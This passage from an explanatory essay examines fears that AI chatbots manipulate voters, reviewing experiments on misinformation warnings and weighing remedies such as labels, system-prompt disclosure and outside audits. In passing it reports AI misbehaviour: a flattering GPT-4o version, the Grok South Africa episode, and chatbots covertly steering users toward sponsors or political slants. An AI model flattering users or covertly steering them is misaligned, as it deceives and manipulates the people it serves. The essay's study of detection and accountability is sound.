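Simon argues that democracy could become more fragile if people think politicians are using AI to meddle in elections, even if they hardly ever do. He partly blames alarmists, but he also worries that governments and news organisations will lose public trust by using AI carelessly.

The danger is greatest after a close result, when losers are looking for an explanation. Simon and Altay warn that losers may reject the outcome, or stop voting because they think the contest is rigged. The third-person effect makes this easier, since people who feel immune to manipulation can still believe it fooled everyone who voted the other way. Fear could also lead governments to pass laws against AI misinformation that are so broad they restrict legitimate speech.

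Some experimental evidence supports these concerns, though it comes from research on disinformation in general. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) divided 1,790 American participants into three groups. One group read an article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation, another read an article that cited the same research but added evidence that disinformation has limited reach and effects, and the third read nothing.

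The alarming article made people slightly less satisfied with how American democracy was working and more supportive of heavy restrictions on online speech. It did not significantly reduce their support for democracy itself or for democratic practices such as accepting election results, so it did not produce the most serious harm critics fear. The balanced article lowered people's sense of threat without these side effects.

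Reassurance may sometimes do harm. A Northwestern University article, *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, describes an experiment by Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett during the 2022 US midterms. Messages about online misinformation lowered satisfaction with democracy whether they described it as highly influential or relatively rare. Perhaps any mention of the subject reminds people of a problem they had not been thinking about.

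### What suspicion is good for

Suspicion can also lead people to use better sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Showing readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones reduced their trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations, and also reduced their trust in the newspaper itself. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which means about a third fewer subscribers had left.

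These readers trusted the news less but valued a reliable newspaper more. People with no source they consider reliable might react differently. The result also gives newspapers a commercial reason to warn their readers about AI, whether or not the warnings are accurate.

A stronger argument for suspicion is that it puts pressure on companies. Simon and Altay accept that vigilance helps hold AI developers accountable, and that overreacting to AI's risks may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. Two cases give this view some support. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users posting examples, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the South Africa episode. Both companies would have had less reason to act without complaints.

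Those complaints were about particular answers from a named product, so the companies could investigate and fix the problem. A general belief that chatbots are brainwashing voters gives a company nothing specific to fix. It also casts some suspicion on other voters, who can't prove they made up their own minds. People can put useful pressure on a company without holding that belief, if they think it might be steering its users and ask for evidence that it isn't.

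### Remedies for each premise

The proposed remedies address different premises of the popular claim, so a remedy that works well can still leave most of the problem unsolved.

| Remedy | Premise it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, training and alerts | Capability | Sound information that people also reject |
| Accuracy requirements | Capability | Misleading selections of true facts |
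| Labels on paid content | Concealment | People who see the label and follow the advice anyway |
| Disclosure of system prompts and training goals | Concealment and agency | Slants that nobody wrote down |
| Outside audits of answers | Concealment and agency | Steering aimed at a few users |

"Sponsored" labels had little or no effect on what eBook shoppers chose. The labels may still be worth having, because shoppers have a right to know about the sponsor even if knowing doesn't change their decision.

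An accuracy requirement would make it harder to promote conspiracy theories, as the experiment with truthful instructions showed. It would do much less to prevent persuasion like that in the sponsored kettle example, where the assistant says only true things. It also wouldn't stop accurate chatbots from changing people's minds, as ChatGPT did with economic beliefs, and a rule that did would remove one of the technology's main benefits.

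Publishing a chatbot's system prompt would expose a written instruction to favour a sponsor, if the published prompt was the real one. Finding a slant introduced in post-training usually requires testing the chatbot's answers.

For *AI and Elections*, the American non-profit States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions in late 2025 and early 2026, on subjects such as registration, polling places and candidates. It checked the quality of the answers and whether they sent people to their state's official election website. The test did not look for hidden steering, but auditors could use the same approach to look for a consistent tilt towards a party or brand. If they found one, they would still need the company's records to learn whether someone had ordered it.

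None of these remedies directly addresses how the effects of steering accumulate, which depends on how often people encounter it in everyday use. Companies could publish how often their chatbots recommend products or raise political subjects that users did not ask about, and auditors could check the figures against a sample of anonymised conversations. The figures would show whether an effect measured in a laboratory could often occur outside it.

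Audits and accuracy requirements have an advantage over warnings because they don't depend on users becoming more suspicious of everything a chatbot tells them. But an audit that finds no steering will reassure only people who trust the auditor. If a message linking ChatGPT to the other party can make people doubt accurate information, a similar message about an auditor could probably make them doubt a clean result. Audits would be harder to dismiss if both parties jointly chose the auditors, and if the auditors published their questions and the chatbots' answers so that anyone could repeat the test.
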